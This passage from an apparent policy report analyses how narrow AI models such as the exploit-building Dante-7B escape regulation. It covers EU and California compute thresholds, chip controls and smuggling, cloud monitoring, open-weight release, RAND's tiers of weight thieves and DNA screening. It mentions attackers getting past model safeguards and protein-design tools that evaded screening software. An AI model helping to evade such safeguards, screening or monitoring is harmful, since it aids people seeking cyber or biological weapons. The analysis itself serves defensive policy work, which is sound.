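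Outflank used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to turn Alibaba's programming model into Dante-7B. The table compares the thresholds with that figure.

| European threshold | FLOP | Multiple of Dante-7B's training |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 12,500 |
| A third of the compute of Dante-7B's base model | 3.7 × 10²³ | 460 |
| General-purpose model | 10²³ | 125 |
| A third of 10²³, if the base model's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 42 |

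At the price Outflank paid for computing, a builder starting from the same base model could spend about $700,000 before the one-third rule applied. Cursor spent far more, using about three times the computing used to train its base model, or nine times the threshold. The rule therefore covers expensive, specialized commercial models but not cheap fine-tuning jobs.

Biological models trained from scratch mostly fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models too. The Commission's test for a general-purpose model includes the ability to generate language, images or video, whereas Evo 2 generates DNA. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that a model built only to transcribe speech is exempt even if it exceeds the compute threshold. Pilz and colleagues put AlphaFold's training compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold for systemic risk.

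These duties also apply only to those who put a model on the European market, so a spy agency that uses its model only internally will not notify the European Commission. The Act can still affect which base model the agency chooses, because publishers of open-weight models are not exempt if their model poses a systemic risk. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's 2025 law SB 53 counts only models above 10²⁶ FLOP as frontier models, so most of those Claude models apparently fall outside its definition.

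Kaplan was answering a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to set limits by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The differences came from reinforcement learning, which also gave Dante-7B its skill, so a limit on pretraining loss would miss a specialist model like Dante-7B.

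The low compute figure worried some supporters of international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for such plans. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure covers only "most" models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He guessed that rebuilding Fable 5 with the latest methods would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. At the efficiency assumed for Dante-7B, that would require about 32,000 H100 chips running for three months, and an unmonitored group would struggle to assemble that many.

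### Chips and cloud customers

American export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, which hinders projects in proportion to the number of chips they need. Training Dante-7B took less than three days on eight chips, which a buyer can get in a single server. Running a large model at scale is harder to hide. Kimi K3's parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. One copy can serve many requests, but a state that wanted to search every program its rivals use would need many copies.

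Some chips get through the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies buy chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or use chips abroad remotely. Senators questioned Huang about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The inquiry continues, and the committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

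A few dozen smuggled chips could equip several projects of Dante-7B's size, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands. Chip controls can therefore slow a Chinese developer's largest runs even if some chips get through. They may also indirectly delay fine-tuned specialized models. If a chip shortage sets Moonshot AI back three months, everyone who builds on its open-weight models has to wait as well.

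An adversary can rent chips instead. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs that could help hackers. A provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but usually not what the customer is training the model to do. It could question the few customers who want 30,000 chips, but too many customers run small jobs to question them all.

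Suppose a provider rents out eight-chip machines for 100,000 jobs a year, ten of which train harmful models. If an automatic check flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, investigators will have to review about 1,000 harmless jobs to find the nine harmful ones. These figures are invented, and nine in ten is optimistic for a check that cannot see the training data. An adversary who owns a few chips can train on them and avoid the check.

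### Publishing the base model

Outflank spent only about $1,600 on computing because Alibaba had already done roughly $2 million worth to train the base model. A rule that kept capable base models private would therefore raise the cost of nearly every specialized model adapted from a general one. It would also stop people from building their own scaffolds around open general models or distilling from open-weight ones. Only models trained from scratch would be unaffected. However, the rule could apply only to future models.

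The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the United States could achieve little by restricting its own companies. An adversary that couldn't get a new American model would download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 instead. In the cost test, b would rise only for tasks that the American model did better.

Özcan and colleagues describe an early case of this mismatch. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to test for this.

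China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, though Özcan and colleagues say the rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. They are unsure whether Beijing will keep tolerating open releases that might give away a strategic advantage. They propose a tiered system in which developers may publish more capable models as they produce better evidence of safety, and government safety institutes help set the tests.

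A short delay before publication seems easier to achieve than a ban. Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 though no American law required it, and British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published its weights. If China and the United States agreed to wait two months before publishing models that can build exploits, defenders everywhere would have that time to prepare.

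Testing a model before release cannot show that it will stay safe, because people keep finding better ways to train old models. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere used just 1,000 worked examples to teach an open-weight model from the previous year to reason at length. A model that passes a safety test in January may fail a better version of the test in December, when thousands of people already have copies.

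A release rule would also sacrifice some benefits of open-weight models. Researchers can study these models in ways that a closed service does not allow, and hospitals or governments can run them without sending private data to a foreign company. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and that open-source software contributes about 2.2 per cent of national output worldwide. Both estimates cover far more than AI models, and Özcan and colleagues admit that studies of open-weight AI itself are scarce. The loss to defenders is clearer, because companies that keep an open-weight model in reserve, in case the US government cuts off closed models again, would no longer have an up-to-date one.

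### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can fine-tune them as freely as an open-weight model's, without waiting for open-weight models to catch up. The resulting narrow model could be better than any built from public models. The table shows RAND's ranking of attackers by the resources they can put into one operation, and how much training a similar sum would buy at the prices worked out earlier.

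| Attacker | People | Money | Time | Training that the money would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | $1,000 | days | unlocking an open-weight model |
| Lone professional | 1 | $10,000 | weeks | the computing for Dante-7B |
| Criminal syndicate | 10 | $1 million | months | a month of fine-tuning on 256 chips |
| Capable state, ordinary operation | 100 | $10 million | a year | a biological model as large as Evo 2 |
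| Leading state, top priority | 1,000 | $1 billion | years | a general frontier model of 2025 |

Theft would be most useful to attackers in the middle of the table. A state with $10 million cannot train a frontier model, but might manage to steal one. In 2024 RAND recommended that developers keep fewer copies of their weights, give fewer employees access to them and prepare for dishonest insiders. It thought developers could not yet withstand the top level of attacker, and would need help from national security agencies to do so. In the meantime, they could aim to stop the lowest three or four levels. That would still help considerably, because a criminal who stole the weights might sell them or publish them for anyone to use.

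### Defences that work whatever the model

Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check the customer's identity. Screening works the same way whether a design came from a biological model such as Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook, so it covers designs from models that limits on Claude cannot affect. A state laboratory that makes its own DNA avoids screening, as does anyone who finds a supplier that does not screen. The 2024 US screening framework covered only buyers with federal research funding.

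Narrow models can also weaken the screening. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that some screening software missed. They had warned the software's makers before publishing, and after an update the software caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

Repairing software has a similar advantage, since no model can exploit a flaw on machines where the fix is installed. Extra layers of defence help especially against weaker models. In the original ExploitBench tests, for example, no open-weight model got past the browser's sandbox. Anyone building a specialist model to defeat such defences has to pay for much more capability.

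### Adaptation and denial

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the best-known case for relying on such defences in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. After the first developer reaches a given AI capability, the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. To keep denying it to others, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller users of computing, and eventually ordinary people's machines. Toner considers this unrealistic and oppressive. She proposes that society prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to everyone else.

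The usual reply is that adaptation takes time, which restricting access provides. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to anyone in April 2026, attackers able to get past its safeguards could have used it that day, leaving almost no time to adapt. Restricted access and slow releases of open weights kept the ability to build exploits from most attackers for about five months.

Five months was far too short to repair open-source software. At about 23 fixes a week, maintainers would need almost three years to clear the roughly 3,500 serious flaws remaining from Anthropic's search. They would have to work about seven times as fast to finish in five months. No access restriction has delayed attackers for anywhere near three years. Toner is therefore right that delay achieves little unless someone pays for the repairs. But that money also does less good if attackers get the capability on the same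 day as the maintainers.

Adapting to biological threats is harder. Updating screening software took months, but developing vaccines or fitting better ventilation in public buildings can take years. Pilz and colleagues add that some technologies favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model. They note that defenders with a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. A five-month buffer would be far too short for such a threat, which strengthens the case for withholding the most sensitive biological data for much longer.
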